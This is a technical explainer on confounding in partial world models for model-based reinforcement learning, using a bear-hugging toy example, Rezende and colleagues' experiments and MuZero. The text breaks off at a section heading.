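The factor π(a₁ | z₁) is the same for both bears, so it cancels, and what remains is p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, z₁). In the uncorrected model the corresponding factor was π(a₁ | s₁), which differs between the bears and can't cancel. The whole proof depends on this conditional independence: given z, the action carries no further information about the state. In a longer plan, the same cancellation takes place at every step. (It also requires π(a₁ | z₁) to be above zero, which is the coverage condition again.)

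Each z in the formula has a distribution that depends on the earlier actions. This matters whenever an action influences what the agent will see, and therefore what it will intend, later on. Pearl and Robins (2013), in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, a paper that first appeared in 1995, derive a formula of the same form and illustrate it with the treatment of AIDS patients. A physician prescribes a dose x₁ of a drug that prevents PCP, a common infection in these patients. A second physician checks whether the patient has had PCP, z, before prescribing another dose, x₂. An episode of PCP indicates a weak immune system, which the records don't show and which also affects survival, y. The effect of a plan that fixes both doses is

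p(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_z p(z | x₁) p(y | x₁, x₂, z)

The formula weights by p(z | x₁), the frequency of PCP among patients who received first dose x₁, because that dose changes how many patients catch PCP. Weighting by p(z), the overall frequency in the records, would be wrong because it ignores this effect. Pearl and Robins recall that textbooks on experiments warn strongly against adjusting for something the treatment affects, since this can hide part of the treatment's effect. The formula therefore uses z only to adjust for the choice of x₂. The corrected model likewise predicts zₜ from hₜ, which includes the earlier actions.

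Pearl and Robins's proof takes the same two steps, dropping later actions and then replacing set actions with observed ones. But they have to rely on physicians reporting which information they consulted, whereas an agent's designers can make the required independence true when they write the program.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* lists three conditions under which observed outcomes equal the outcomes of setting an action: coverage, consistency and conditional exchangeability. Consistency means that an action has the same result whether the policy chose it or someone set it. Conditional exchangeability means that among cases with the same recorded history, those with different actions don't otherwise differ in what their outcomes would be. The corrected model meets this last condition only if the agent chooses its action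 from z and nothing else, so letting other information influence the choice, even by accident, breaks the condition.

Suppose that the agent in the forest explores on 20% of its visits when it meets a teddy, and never when it meets a grizzly. Recording the intention is then no longer enough. Every hug that follows an intention to run involves a teddy, so the model learns that such hugs are worth 1. Hugs after an intention to hug come out at about 0.84, and the model values hugging every bear at about 0.92 instead of 0.25. The error arises because the rate of exploration depends on the bear and is missing from the log. Coverage is not the cause, since both actions occur after both intentions. Recording the rate as part of z would restore the independence, but the model would then have no examples of the agent hugging a bear after intending to run when the rate is zero.

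### Changing the policy instead of fixing the actions

With the actions fixed in advance, even a correct model can offer the planner only 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running. The value of 0.425 becomes available because the planner changes the policy, replacing π(a | z) with its own ψ(a | h, z). In the forest, the two kinds of planning compute

fixed sequence: max_a₁ Σ_z₁ p(z₁ | h₁) E[r₂ | h₁, z₁, a₁] = max(0.25, 0) = 0.25

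policy: Σ_z₁ p(z₁ | h₁) max_a₁ E[r₂ | h₁, z₁, a₁] = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425

The planner with a fixed sequence must choose one action for both values of z₁, while the planner with a policy can choose the better action for each, so it never does worse. In a search tree, using a policy adds a branching point for z between consecutive actions, with one branch for each value of z.

The difference can change the decision. If the reward for staying at home were 0.4 instead of 0.6, an agent that could see the bear before acting should go to the forest, where it can get 0.5. A planner restricted to fixed action sequences would value the forest at 0.25 and stay at home. A planner using the corrected model would value the forest at 0.425 and go there.

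Medicine also needs rules rather than fixed sequences of treatments. *A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* (2013) uses the term dynamic decision strategy for an algorithm that takes a patient's recorded history at each stage and returns the next treatment. Data that are enough to predict the effect of a fixed course of treatment may not be enough to predict the effect of such a strategy. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (Tian, 2012) describes a causal graph in which the data determine the effect of fixed actions but not the effect of a rule that responds to an observed variable.

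Tian also restates a condition, due to the statisticians Philip Dawid and Vanessa Didelez, under which this difficulty disappears. If the data include every direct cause of the actions, they determine the effect of any new policy that uses only recorded variables. The two-stage agent satisfies this condition by construction. The only direct cause of each action after the first is z, and the first action depends on s₀, which the model receives. The effect of a new policy over a whole plan is then

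p_do(ψ)(yₙ₊₁ | s₀) = Σ ψ(a₀ | s₀) [Πₜ p(zₜ | hₜ) ψ(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ)] p(yₙ₊₁ | hₙ₊₁)

where the sum runs over all the actions and all the values of z. It differs from the formula for fixed actions only in the factors ψ, which the planner supplies.

A real agent could carry out ψ in the real forest, even though ψ depends on h, which exists only inside the model. The reading notes in *Causally Correct Partial Models* describe this dependence as confusing, but h is a summary of the starting state and of the actions and values of z since then, and the agent has all of these in its log. The agent would look at the bear, form an intention using the old rule m, and use ψ to choose whether to act on it. The rule m has to stay as it was while the agent collected the data, because the model has learned how often that rule produces each intention.

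If ψ depends on h, a plan can also combine evidence from several steps. Suppose the agent that meets the same bear on three days forms a new intention each day, which is right with probability 0.9. The uncorrected model's estimate for three hugs was 2.83. The corrected model gives the correct value of 0.75, or 0.25 per hug. In its simulations, only the values of z change the probability that the bear is a teddy.

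A planner that uses those values can do much better than 0.75. On the first day it hugs if the intention is to hug, which is worth 0.425. On the second day it has two intentions to use. If both are to hug, the bear is a teddy with probability 0.99. If they disagree, the two kinds of bear are equally likely, and a hug is still worth 0.25. The planner therefore hugs unless both intentions are to run, which gives 0.4475 on average. On the third day it follows the majority of the three intentions, which gives 0.479. The plan is worth about 1.35 in total, compared with 1.5 for an agent that chooses its action based on the bear it sees.

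## What should the recorded variable contain, and what can the corrected model not evaluate?

The plan for three days in the forest falls short of 1.5 because the agent's intention is an imperfect record of the bear. A more detailed z would narrow the gap, but the model would have more to predict and a tree search would have more branches to follow.

Any choice of z must meet two conditions, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states for single steps. It must block every backdoor path from the action to the next state, and no part of it may be an effect of the action. Including whether the bear growled after the hug would violate the second condition, because the growl is an effect of the hug.

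### Seven choices

Rezende and colleagues discuss the following options, where nₐ is again the number of available actions.

| Recorded variable z | What the model has to predict | Branches added between two actions | Does it block all the confounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | None | Only if the behavior policy ignores what the agent sees |
| Intended action | One of nₐ actions | nₐ | Yes |
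| Action probabilities | nₐ probabilities | No fixed limit | Yes |
| A layer of the policy network | Every unit in the layer | Depends on its precision | Yes, if nothing bypasses the layer |
| Agent state | The whole state | Far too many to list | Yes |
| Intended action plus b extra bits | Both | Up to nₐ × 2ᵇ | Yes |
| Cluster index | One of K clusters | K | Not guaranteed |

Recording nothing adds no overhead, but the planner can then compare only fixed action sequences. Fyksen (2024) studied planning with the interventional values of such sequences in an Edinburgh master's thesis, *Mitigating Overestimation in Stochastic Environments*. These values are no longer inflated, but they underestimate the reward an agent can get by reacting to what it sees. In several environments with random events, the inflated values still tended to harm the agent's policy more than the underestimates did.

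The intended action is the natural variable to record for a tree search. With two actions, a five-step plan has 2 × 4⁴ = 512 paths, compared with 32 if only the actions branch. The number of paths doesn't depend on how complicated the agent's surroundings look. A planner like MuZero also needs no extra network, because MuZero already trains one to predict the agent's next action, and Rezende and colleagues reused it for p(z | h).

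Action probabilities can contain more information than the intended action. Suppose the policy hugs a teddy with probability 0.9 and a grizzly with probability 0.1. A record of that probability identifies the bear exactly, whereas a record of the intention is wrong one time in ten. The planner can then hug only the teddies and value the forest at 0.5 instead of 0.425. But probabilities vary continuously, so a tree search can't give every possible set its own branch. For a 3D maze, Rezende's group had to model them with a mixture of ten Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over sets of probabilities.

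Recording the agent state would also give 0.5 in the forest, but the state contains everything else the agent keeps track of. If that includes the color of the sky, the model has to predict it, and the simulations vary with it for no benefit. The recurrent network in the 3D experiments has 512 units, so with a state of that size, the model would have to predict 512 numbers at each step.

A layer partway through the policy network may be smaller, but the designers must decide how precisely to record its values. If the record rounds away differences that the rest of the network uses, those differences can still connect the state to the action. If the policy itself rounds the layer's values, this problem doesn't arise, but eight units with four possible values each already have 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. If the layer is the output of an encoder that adds random noise, the designers know the distribution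 it was drawn from and can train p(z | h) to match that distribution.

Once z contains something that blocks the confounding, such as the intended action, the designers can add any other information that would help the planner, as long as the agent had that information before acting. Rezende and colleagues suggest a small, coarse copy of the input. In the forest, adding one bit to record which bear the agent met would raise the planner's value to 0.5 and increase the number of branches from two to four.

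### Why a cluster index can fail

To keep the number of branches small, Rezende's group also tried sorting the contents of a large layer, or whole observations, into K clusters and using the number of the cluster as z. If x is the layer, training minimizes

min_z [−β log p(z | h) − log p(x | h, z)]

where β is between 0 and 1. The second term measures how badly cluster z describes x. The first penalizes clusters that were hard to predict, and a small β makes that penalty light, which encourages the model to put information into z. Only the best-fitting cluster is trained on each example, so the model uses no more clusters than it needs.

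Rezende and colleagues warn that the index is not guaranteed to be sufficient unless the clusters reproduce x perfectly. Suppose we sort the agent's photographs into two clusters, and that the cluster matches the bear 80% of the time. The agent itself still looks at the bear, and acts correctly with probability 0.9. In the cluster that is mostly teddies, hugs of teddies make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the visits and hugs of grizzlies 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the model values a hug at 0.96. The true value there is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.7. In the other cluster the model's value is 0.54, and the true value is −0.2. For hugging every bear the planner gets

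0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.75

compared with 0.85 from a model with no z at all and a true value of 0.25. A variable that is right about the bear four times out of five has removed only a sixth of the error, and the planner would still give up 0.6 at home.

An intention that matched the bear only 60% of the time would give exactly 0.25. The correction depends on whether the agent chose its action from z, and a variable can describe the bear well without having been used to choose the action. The designers could repair the cluster index by adding the intended action to it.

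More clusters would help, but the number needed may be unrealistically large. If a photograph contains ten irrelevant details that can each be present or absent, it takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 clusters to separate every version of every bear. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the same trade-off for a related method that compresses observations into a limited set of codes. More codes preserve more information but may make the search require more computation. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022) lists 32 codes for all experiments with Stochastic MuZero, a version of MuZero for games with chance events. With two actions and 32 codes, a five-step plan has 2 × 64⁴, or about 34 million, paths. The search samples these paths, using 100 simulations per move in the puzzle game 2048 and 1,600 in backgammon.

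### Policies outside the model's reach

Even with a z that blocks all the confounding, the corrected model can evaluate only policies of the form

ψ(aₜ | s₀, a₀ … aₜ₋₁, z₁ … zₜ)

Such a policy can use the starting state, the earlier actions and the values of z so far. It can't use anything else the agent sees along the way, and the rule m(z | s) that produces z has to stay fixed.

In the forest, this makes the best plan depend on how good the old intentions were. Let q be the probability that the intention is right. The planner can follow the intention, hug every bear, or do the opposite of what the agent intended, and the best of these is worth

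max(0.75q − 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 − 0.75q)

At q = 0.9 the planner follows the intention and gets 0.425. At q = 0.5 the intention carries no information about the bear, so the planner hugs every bear and gets 0.25. At q = 0.1 the old policy earns −0.175 per visit without exploration. But an intention to run then means that the bear is probably a teddy, so the planner does the opposite of the intention each time and gets 0.425, as much as when the intention is usually right. For any q between 1/3 and 2/3 the intention is too unreliable to change what the planner does, and the value stays at 0.25.

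All of these values are correct, and a real agent could earn them, but they are below the 0.5 that an agent can earn by looking at the bear and choosing well. The reading notes in *Causally Correct Partial Models* make this their main criticism. They call the policies that the model can evaluate "a restricted subset of all policies one could use", because m is fixed and the new policy gets only second-hand information about past observations. According to the notes, this is why the corrected model doesn't always find the best policy in the first experiment by Rezende's group.

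The restriction comes from the data, not from how the planner searches. Suppose the two kinds of bear look different in one forest, but the agent carelessly forms the wrong intention on one visit in ten. In another forest, the agent is never careless, but one bear in ten looks like the other kind. Both forests produce the same records of intentions, actions and rewards. A more careful agent could earn 0.5 in the first forest, but no agent that relies on appearance can earn more than 0.425 in the second. A model trained on these records therefore can't predict whether better intentions would help.

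Rezende and colleagues propose collecting new data and retraining. The model can always evaluate the policy that produced its training data, so to evaluate a policy that depends on other features, the agent can follow that policy for a while and retrain the model on the new data. The agent can also improve its policy within this framework. An agent that replans after meeting the bear already makes the right choice. If its intentions now come from this second round of planning, q rises toward 1, and a retrained model will value the forest at 0.5.

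This works as long as the agent keeps visiting the places where it could improve. Suppose staying at home gave a reward of 0.45. With q = 0.9, the planner would value the forest at 0.425 and stay at home, although a better agent could get 0.5 in the forest. It would collect the data that could change this choice only if exploration sometimes sent it to the forest. Mixing in old records also causes errors. If half the training data came from intentions with q = 0.9 and half from perfect ones, the model would value the forest at about 0.46, which is wrong for both rules.

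In their comparison of the three kinds of model, Rezende and colleagues list these differences:

| | Autoregressive | Uncorrected partial | Corrected partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally correct | Always | In deterministic environments, or when simulating the behavior policy | Always |
| Policies it can evaluate | Any | Those that use s₀ and earlier actions | Those that use s₀, earlier actions and z |
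| What can change in the behavior policy without affecting the trained model | The whole policy | Nothing | The step from z to the action |
| Training | Once | Repeated as the policy changes | Repeated as the policy changes |

For the corrected model, "Always" applies only to the policies in the row below. The comparison also assumes coverage, since even an autoregressive model needs retraining if a new policy takes the agent somewhere it has never been.

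### Coverage and exploration

The corrected model requires every action to have a positive probability after every value of z, so an agent that records its intentions must sometimes depart from them through random exploration. This lowers its reward while it collects data. With q = 0.9, an agent that explores on a fraction ε of visits earns 0.425 − 0.3ε per visit, so exploring on 20% of visits reduces its reward by 0.06 per visit. Exploring less reduces this loss but slows learning. To see 50 hugs that followed an intention to run, the agent needs about 200/ε visits, which is 1,000 visits at ε = 0.2 and 200,000 at ε = 0.001.

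Longer plans need far more data. Rezende's group used ε = 0.01 in its tree-search experiments and trained the model to predict up to five steps ahead. With two actions, the agent would depart from its intention once in 200 choices, and at four steps in a row about once in 1.6 billion attempts. The proof requires only that this probability be positive, but in practice the network has to estimate the value of a plan with four consecutive departures from stretches of data in which the agent departed less often.

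With no exploration at all, p(r₂ | z₁, a₁) is undefined whenever the action differs from the intention, because there are no such cases to average. A neural network still returns a number for them. In the forest, every recorded hug would follow an intention to hug, so z and the action would always be the same. A network that ignored z and predicted 0.85 for every hug would fit these records as well as a correct one. The planner would then value hugging every bear at

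0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.85

which is the full error of the uncorrected model. The records are compatible with any value from 0.175 to 0.925, the same range as if nobody had recorded z. Rezende's group saw this kind of optimism return late in training in the 3D maze, when the agent's policy had become nearly deterministic.

A more informative z makes coverage harder. If z is the agent state, the agent has to try every action in every state that the planner might simulate. If z is the set of action probabilities, the policy must never give an action zero probability, which rules out deterministic policies. Coverage is easier if z is the intended action, because the agent can try an unintended action in any of the situations that led to the same intention.

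### Changes in the environment

The correction protects a model against changes in policy but not in the environment. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also notes this limit.

Suppose the share of teddies in the forest falls from 50% to 20%, while the agent's intentions remain right 90% of the time. Following those intentions now earns 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.14 per visit, but a corrected model trained on the old forest still predicts 0.425. Both its components are out of date, because the agent now intends to hug on 26% of its visits instead of 50%, and a hug after an intention to hug is worth 0.54 instead of 0.85.

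An autoregressive model of the old forest would also be wrong, because it would generate too many teddies. But it would still correctly predict what happens when the agent hugs a particular bear, so it would only need to relearn the share of teddies. The corrected model doesn't make a separate prediction for each bear. Its value for a hug includes the old share of teddies, so it has to relearn that value.

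## What did the experiments find?

In 2020, Rezende and colleagues tested the correction on the two bear games, a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, and a simulated 3D maze. They started with calculations that involve no learning.

### Exact calculations on the bear games

FuzzyBear is small enough that Rezende and colleagues could calculate a perfectly trained model's predictions from the game's probabilities and the behavior policy. They did this for 500 randomly generated behavior policies. For each policy, they calculated the value of the best plan according to an uncorrected model and according to a corrected model that records the intended action. They plotted both values against the behavior policy's actual average reward. Any error in these plots comes from the type of model, because a perfectly trained model isn't limited by data or capacity.

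The pattern is easy to reproduce by hand. Let v be the behavior policy's average reward per visit and h the share of visits on which it hugs the bear. Only hugs change the reward, so the uncorrected model values a hug at v / h. In the corrected model, following the intention is worth v, hugging every bear 0.25 and reversing the intention 0.25 − v, so the best plan is worth

max(v, 0.25, 0.25 − v)

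Some examples show how the two models differ:

| Teddies hugged | Grizzlies hugged | Real average reward, v | Best plan, uncorrected model | Best plan, corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 90% | −0.175 | 0 | 0.425 |
| 0% | 100% | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Rezende and colleagues report three findings from their plot, and the table is consistent with them. First, the corrected value is never below what the behavior policy earns, and an agent could always achieve it in the real game. Second, the uncorrected model is too optimistic about good policies. Third, it is too pessimistic about bad ones. Whenever v is negative, the uncorrected model's best plan is to run, although the corrected model finds a plan worth more than 0.25.

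They also say the uncorrected model grows more optimistic as the behavior policy improves. This is generally true, but the third and fourth rows have the same average reward and very different errors, because the error depends on how selective the agent was when it hugged. An agent that hugs one teddy in four and no grizzlies is mediocre, but it produces the largest possible overestimate because every hug in its records went well.

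The group also took an otherwise optimal policy and varied its exploration rate ε up to 1. As ε rises, the uncorrected model's value for the forest falls from almost 1.0 to 0.25, while the corrected model's value stays at 0.5. This holds even at ε = 1, when the agent's actions are random, because the log still contains the agent's intended actions and the planner can use a rule that follows them.

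The group repeated both calculations for AvoidFuzzyBear, where the reward for staying at home is 0.6. The corrected model gave 0.6 for every behavior policy, while the uncorrected model's values varied and were too high. Rezende and colleagues write that the uncorrected model led the planner to choose the forest, but the formula v / h implies that this happens only for some policies. The value of v / h exceeds 0.6 when the agent hugs teddies more than 2.75 times as often as grizzlies. If both hugging rates were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100%, about 18% of policies would meet that condition. A random policy is usually not selective enough to mislead the planner, but one improved by training may be.

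These results all follow from the definitions, so they confirm the derivation and show how large the error can be. They can't show whether a neural network trained on a limited number of visits would learn either model well.

### Learned models and tree search

The next experiments used neural networks trained by gradient descent, and a tree search chose the agent's real actions. Rezende's group ran each experiment with at least eight random seeds and plotted 95% confidence intervals. They tuned the learning rate, the exploration rate and the weight on predicting the intended action by trying multiples of three, and chose an exploration rate of 0.01. At that rate, a perfectly trained uncorrected model would value "visit, hug" at 0.99 if the agent otherwise behaved optimally, so the error can be large at this setting.

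The AvoidFuzzyBear experiments used expectimax, a search that examines every branch, taking the highest value at each decision and the probability-weighted average at each chance event. A search of depth 3 is enough because the agent decides whether to visit the forest, a chance event follows, and the agent then decides whether to hug. In the corrected model, that chance event is the intended action, drawn from p(z | h).

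Only the uncorrected model failed to solve the task. Its search consistently favored the forest, but only at depth 3 or more. Shallower searches stop before the choice between hugging and running, and rely on the predicted value of entering the forest, which is unbiased. The failure therefore appeared at the depth the theory predicts. A fault in the network or the tuning is an unlikely explanation, since either could have affected the shallower searches too.

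The group also tried models that recorded which cluster the agent's observation or action probabilities fell into. Both kinds solved AvoidFuzzyBear. This is weak evidence for clustering in general, because a game with two bears needs very few clusters to describe what the agent sees.

A further test on AvoidFuzzyBear used Monte Carlo tree search in the style of MuZero. The search ran 50 simulations per decision, each extending the tree in a direction that had looked promising so far, rather than examining every branch. The group also raised the probability of meeting a teddy to 0.55. The best average reward in the forest is then 0.55, compared with 0.6 at home, so an agent that replans after meeting the bear loses only 0.05 by always entering the forest.

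That difference is small and hard to see in a plot, and the search also hid part of the error. Rezende and colleagues write that MuZero did surprisingly well with an uncorrected model in environments with chance events, which they attribute to features of its search. They add that it has less trouble on AvoidFuzzyBear when teddies are in the minority. The test at 0.55 put teddies in the majority, where the problem is easier to see, so we can't infer from it how often a planner of this kind would go wrong in other versions of the game.

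### MiniPacman

The bear games were designed to produce the error. The group also used MiniPacman, a small 2D ghost game from earlier work, to test whether the error matters in an environment that wasn't designed to produce it. Each ghost moves with probability 0.5 at each step, so the game is unpredictable. To make it harder, the group started with two ghosts and added another after every two levels. They also drew the direction each ghost was moving into the image, so that a single frame would contain more of the information the agent needs.

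Confounding could arise here because a competent player enters a corridor when the ghosts have left it. In the records, entering a corridor is therefore a sign that it was safe, so an uncorrected model would predict too little danger for a plan to enter the corridor three steps from now.

All the models learned from the same data, collected by one pretrained policy. The group chose this design to reduce variance and rule out differences in exploration. Otherwise, a model that planned better would also have collected better data, which would have confounded the comparison. The pretrained policy was a strong player. It came from an expectimax search of depth 1, which amounts to choosing the action with the highest predicted value.

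With both Monte Carlo tree search and expectimax, the uncorrected model earned what Rezende and colleagues call "visibly smaller reward" than the corrected one. With Monte Carlo tree search, the corrected model found a policy much better than the pretrained one. Expectimax did worse when it learned from the pretrained policy's data than when it learned from its own play. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an agent learning from another policy's data never gets to try the actions its search proposes.

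In this comparison, the group ran the uncorrected model in a search tree that still contained the chance events for z, although the model ignored their outcomes. They advise against this combination but found that it helped the uncorrected model. The extra branches make the tree shallower, so the search relies more on values close to the starting state, where there is no bias. A deeper search might have produced a larger gap between the models.

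The MiniPacman result is harder to interpret than the AvoidFuzzyBear one because the corrected model both removes the bias and lets the planner consider plans that react to z. In AvoidFuzzyBear the bias alone explains the wrong choice, but in MiniPacman either change could have produced the higher score. Separating their effects would require a third model that gives unbiased values for fixed sequences. Fyksen found that inflated values tended to do more harm than unbiased values for fixed sequences, which suggests that the bias accounts for at least part of such a gap in scores.

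The paper presents the MiniPacman scores as learning curves and does not list final values in its text. The curves show how the models rank, but readers have to estimate from the plot how many points the correction adds.

### Learning a policy inside the model

An appendix to the paper describes a test without any tree search. The test used Dyna, an approach in which an agent learns from experience generated by its model as if that experience were real. The agent learned by a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more probable if it led to more reward than expected. This method needs only rewards, estimated values, action probabilities and the ends of episodes, and a partial model can supply these without generating observations.

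The policy that acts in the real world depends on the agent state s, but only h and z are available inside a simulation. The group therefore trained two policies together. The real policy chooses the first action of each simulation, and a second policy, which depends on h and z, chooses the rest. They also trained two estimates of future reward, one from s and one from h, and penalized any difference between them, so that a simulation could end after a few steps with a sensible estimate of the later reward.

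The training data for AvoidFuzzyBear came from an imperfect policy. The agent went to the forest half the time and otherwise stayed at home, and once in the forest it acted correctly with probability 0.9. Rezende and colleagues intended this to represent an agent that is still learning or has been pursuing a different goal, such as exploration.

A perfect uncorrected model of these data assigns "visit, hug" a value of 0.85, compared with 0.6 for staying at home. In a corrected model, the forest is worth at most 0.5, whether the agent's mistakes came from its intentions or from random exploration. Over 50 runs, the policy trained in the uncorrected model earned less than 0.6 in the real game, although the model predicted more. The policy trained in the corrected model earned 0.6, as the model predicted.

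This is the clearest of the learned results, because Rezende and colleagues measured both the predicted and the achieved reward. A low score alone could mean that a policy had not finished learning, but under the theory, confounding should produce a low score together with a high prediction. The experiment also shows that the problem occurs outside tree search. However, the game has only one decision that matters, and they call the experiment a proof of principle.

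### The 3D maze

The last experiment checked the models' predictions directly, in an environment with realistic images. An agent starts in a walled-off corridor of a T-shaped maze. Food appears at random on the left or the right, and the wall colors change every episode. A trained agent looks for the food and walks to it. An agent whose path was fixed in advance would find food about half the time.

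The models in the maze experiment generate images so that one can check whether food appears in them. They are still partial models because the generated images are not fed back in. In 2019, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues found in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* that such a model learns stable representations only if it predicts several steps ahead and has an expressive image generator. The maze experiment uses the same kind of model. The group recorded the agent's action probabilities as z. The agent and the model trained at the same time, and the model learned from the data the agent was currently collecting.

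To test a model, the group gave it three frames that did not reveal where the food was, followed by the actions the real agent took next. The model generated a sequence of images, called a rollout. The group produced five rollouts for each of 30 episodes in each of five training runs, 750 in all, and used an automatic color match to detect food in the first 25 frames.

The real agent had seen the food before turning, so its turn revealed the food's location. The uncorrected model used this information and generated food much more often than it should have. The corrected model, which drew its own values of z, generated food in around 50% of rollouts. This is correct because the actions were fixed and the simulated food could be on either side.

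As a control, the researchers gave the corrected model the real agent's values of z along with its actions, and the model then generated food consistently. This showed that the model had learned that a turn leads to food when the action probabilities favor that turn. The 50% arose because the model drew those probabilities at random when it wasn't given them.

The maze experiment shows that the error still occurs in a large network that learns from images, and that the correction still works there. No planner used the maze model to choose actions, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction improves an agent's behavior. The share of the uncorrected model's rollouts that contain food is given only in a bar chart.

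### When the corrected model became too optimistic

The result of about 50% depends on when the group generated the rollouts. They generated them soon after the agent reached its best performance, at 15 to 20 million frames of experience, and before its action probabilities became too extreme. An appendix plot shows that later in training, as the policy becomes more deterministic, the corrected model generates food more and more often, until it is over-optimistic in much the same way as the uncorrected model.

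This result is consistent with the paper's comparison of models, which lists the corrected model as "always" causally correct. The agent in the maze drew its actions from the recorded probabilities both early and late in training, so z continued to block the confounding. The model lost coverage because the episodes in which the agent turned away from the food disappeared.

The trouble can begin long before those episodes vanish completely. Suppose the agent turns the wrong way with probability δ, and its recorded probabilities always show which side it prefers. A model that ignores z would predict food with probability 1 − δ after every turn. Compared with a model that uses z correctly, its average loss per episode is higher by

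−δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

bits. With δ = 0.2 the difference is 0.72 bits. It shrinks to 0.08 bits at δ = 0.01 and to 0.011 bits at δ = 0.001. The same training also has to make the network predict every pixel of the images, so a hundredth of a bit gives it very little reason to learn what a wrong turn leads to.

So the failure does not refute the theorem, but it limits what "always" can mean in practice. The formula is correct for any policy with some exploration, but a trained network is correct only if the agent still takes unintended actions often enough for the network to learn from them, which successful agents tend to do less and less. The uncorrected model also makes its largest errors for nearly deterministic, well-trained policies, so these are the policies for which a designer would most want the correction.

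Rezende and colleagues state that random exploration at a fixed rate above zero avoids the problem. This is plausible, since such exploration keeps δ from shrinking to zero, but they report no maze run that tests it. In the main experiments, a small training bonus for varied actions was the main thing keeping the probabilities apart, and it was evidently not enough. A fixed rate may also have to be fairly high in a maze, because a single random step changes the agent's direction only a little and the agent can correct it on the next step. The agent would have to deviate from its intended actions several times in a row to enter the wrong arm by accident.

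### Replications and later uses

No other group appears to have published a replication of these experiments in the six years since. Later work has mostly described the method. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, explains why designers are free to choose a backdoor variable inside their own agent, using the intended action as its example. The method also appears in a patent by Rezende, Gregor and colleagues, *Controlling Agents Using Causally Correct Environment Models*, but a patent is not evidence of how well a method performs.

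The closest thing to a larger test of the error is a chess experiment in the 2021 work by Ozair and colleagues on compressed codes. It is not fully independent of the 2020 paper, since Ioannis Antonoglou worked on both and both teams were at DeepMind. Ozair's team trained versions of MuZero on about 3.5 million recorded human games. One version received both players' moves. The other received only one player's moves and treated the opponent as part of the environment, which makes it an uncorrected partial model. Human players take a piece when the opponent has just left it undefended, so a capture in the records is a sign that taking the piece was safe.

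The version with one player's moves did considerably worse against the chess program Stockfish, in matches of 200 games. More simulations per move made it play even worse. A biased model would be expected to do this, because a longer search has more chances to find a sequence that the model overrates. Ozair and colleagues attribute the decline more generally to the model's failure to account for the opponent's unseen moves. Their experiment does not show how much of the decline comes from the false evidence in the player's own moves, and how much from the simpler problem that a fixed sequence cannot respond to the opponent.

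Their own model, which adds a code for what the environment did, matched the version that received both players' moves, but only when the search used the opponent's reply that was worst for the agent. It played worse when the search averaged over replies, as the corrected model does with z, and more simulations did not seem to help. According to the team, the model had learned how human players of very different strengths reply, and Stockfish does not play like them. A causal correction does not cover this kind of change in the environment.

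Ozair and colleagues also give a practical reason why others may not have adopted the 2020 method. It requires recording the backdoor variable while the agent collects data. The chess experiment could not have used the correction because nobody recorded what the human players intended before they moved.

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) tests whether a learned model of a robot pushing a block uses the actions it receives. When the researchers replaced the robot's action with another that the planner had proposed in the same state, the one-step prediction error rose by about 9%, so the action had a modest influence on the prediction. Substituting actions from other moments raised the error more at longer horizons. The researchers caution against interpreting this larger rise as an effect of the actions, because the robot chose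 its later actions after seeing what had happened, so those actions carry information about future states. They regard only the one-step test as close to causal.

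## Why do planners such as MuZero work well without the correction?

In the chess experiment by Ozair and colleagues, MuZero played badly when its model received only one player's moves. Yet the original MuZero became superhuman at chess, even though its model also receives no observations after the position where planning starts. The games it played and the way it searches both help explain the difference.

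### MuZero's model

Schrittwieser and colleagues built the model from three neural networks. The representation network turns everything the agent has observed so far into a model state, h₀. The dynamics network takes a model state and an action, and returns a reward and the next model state. The prediction network takes a model state and returns a probability for each possible next action, p, and a value, v, which is the expected sum of later rewards:

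h₀ = representation(o₁ … oₜ)

rₖ₊₁, hₖ₊₁ = dynamics(hₖ, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = prediction(hₖ)

Observations enter only in the first line. After that, the model state depends on the actions alone, which makes this an uncorrected partial model.

In training, the model steps through five recorded actions at a time. Its predicted rewards have to match the rewards the agent received, its action probabilities have to match the choices of the search, and its values have to match what the agent went on to earn. With perfect training, the value becomes

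vₖ = E[rewards after step k | o₁ … oₜ, a₀ … aₖ₋₁]

This is an observational conditional, because the recorded actions came from an agent that could see what was happening.

MuZero's designers aimed for value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model is value equivalent for a set of policies if it predicts the right value for each of them, whatever else it leaves out. Planning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the set includes every deterministic policy, but MuZero's data come only from policies it has followed.

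### Games without confounding

Go, chess and shogi have no chance events, and both players see the whole board. MuZero's search tree includes both players' moves, so the starting position and the moves determine every later position. A planned move therefore can't be evidence about anything the model is missing.

MuZero's results in Go are what one would expect from an unbiased model. Schrittwieser's team let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searched using the real rules. By contrast, the model in the single-player chess experiment did worse with more search.

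MuZero also beat the previous best agent in 42 of 57 Atari games, but it relied less on planning there. More search helped only slightly, and the benefit leveled off at around 100 simulations per move. The agent already played well when it chose moves using the action probabilities alone, so a biased plan could do only limited damage.

MuZero's basic design is still in use. For example, *OptionZero* (2025) describes a newer planner that builds on MuZero's three networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes standard MuZero as strongest in environments that are deterministic or close enough to be treated that way.

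### Four features of the search

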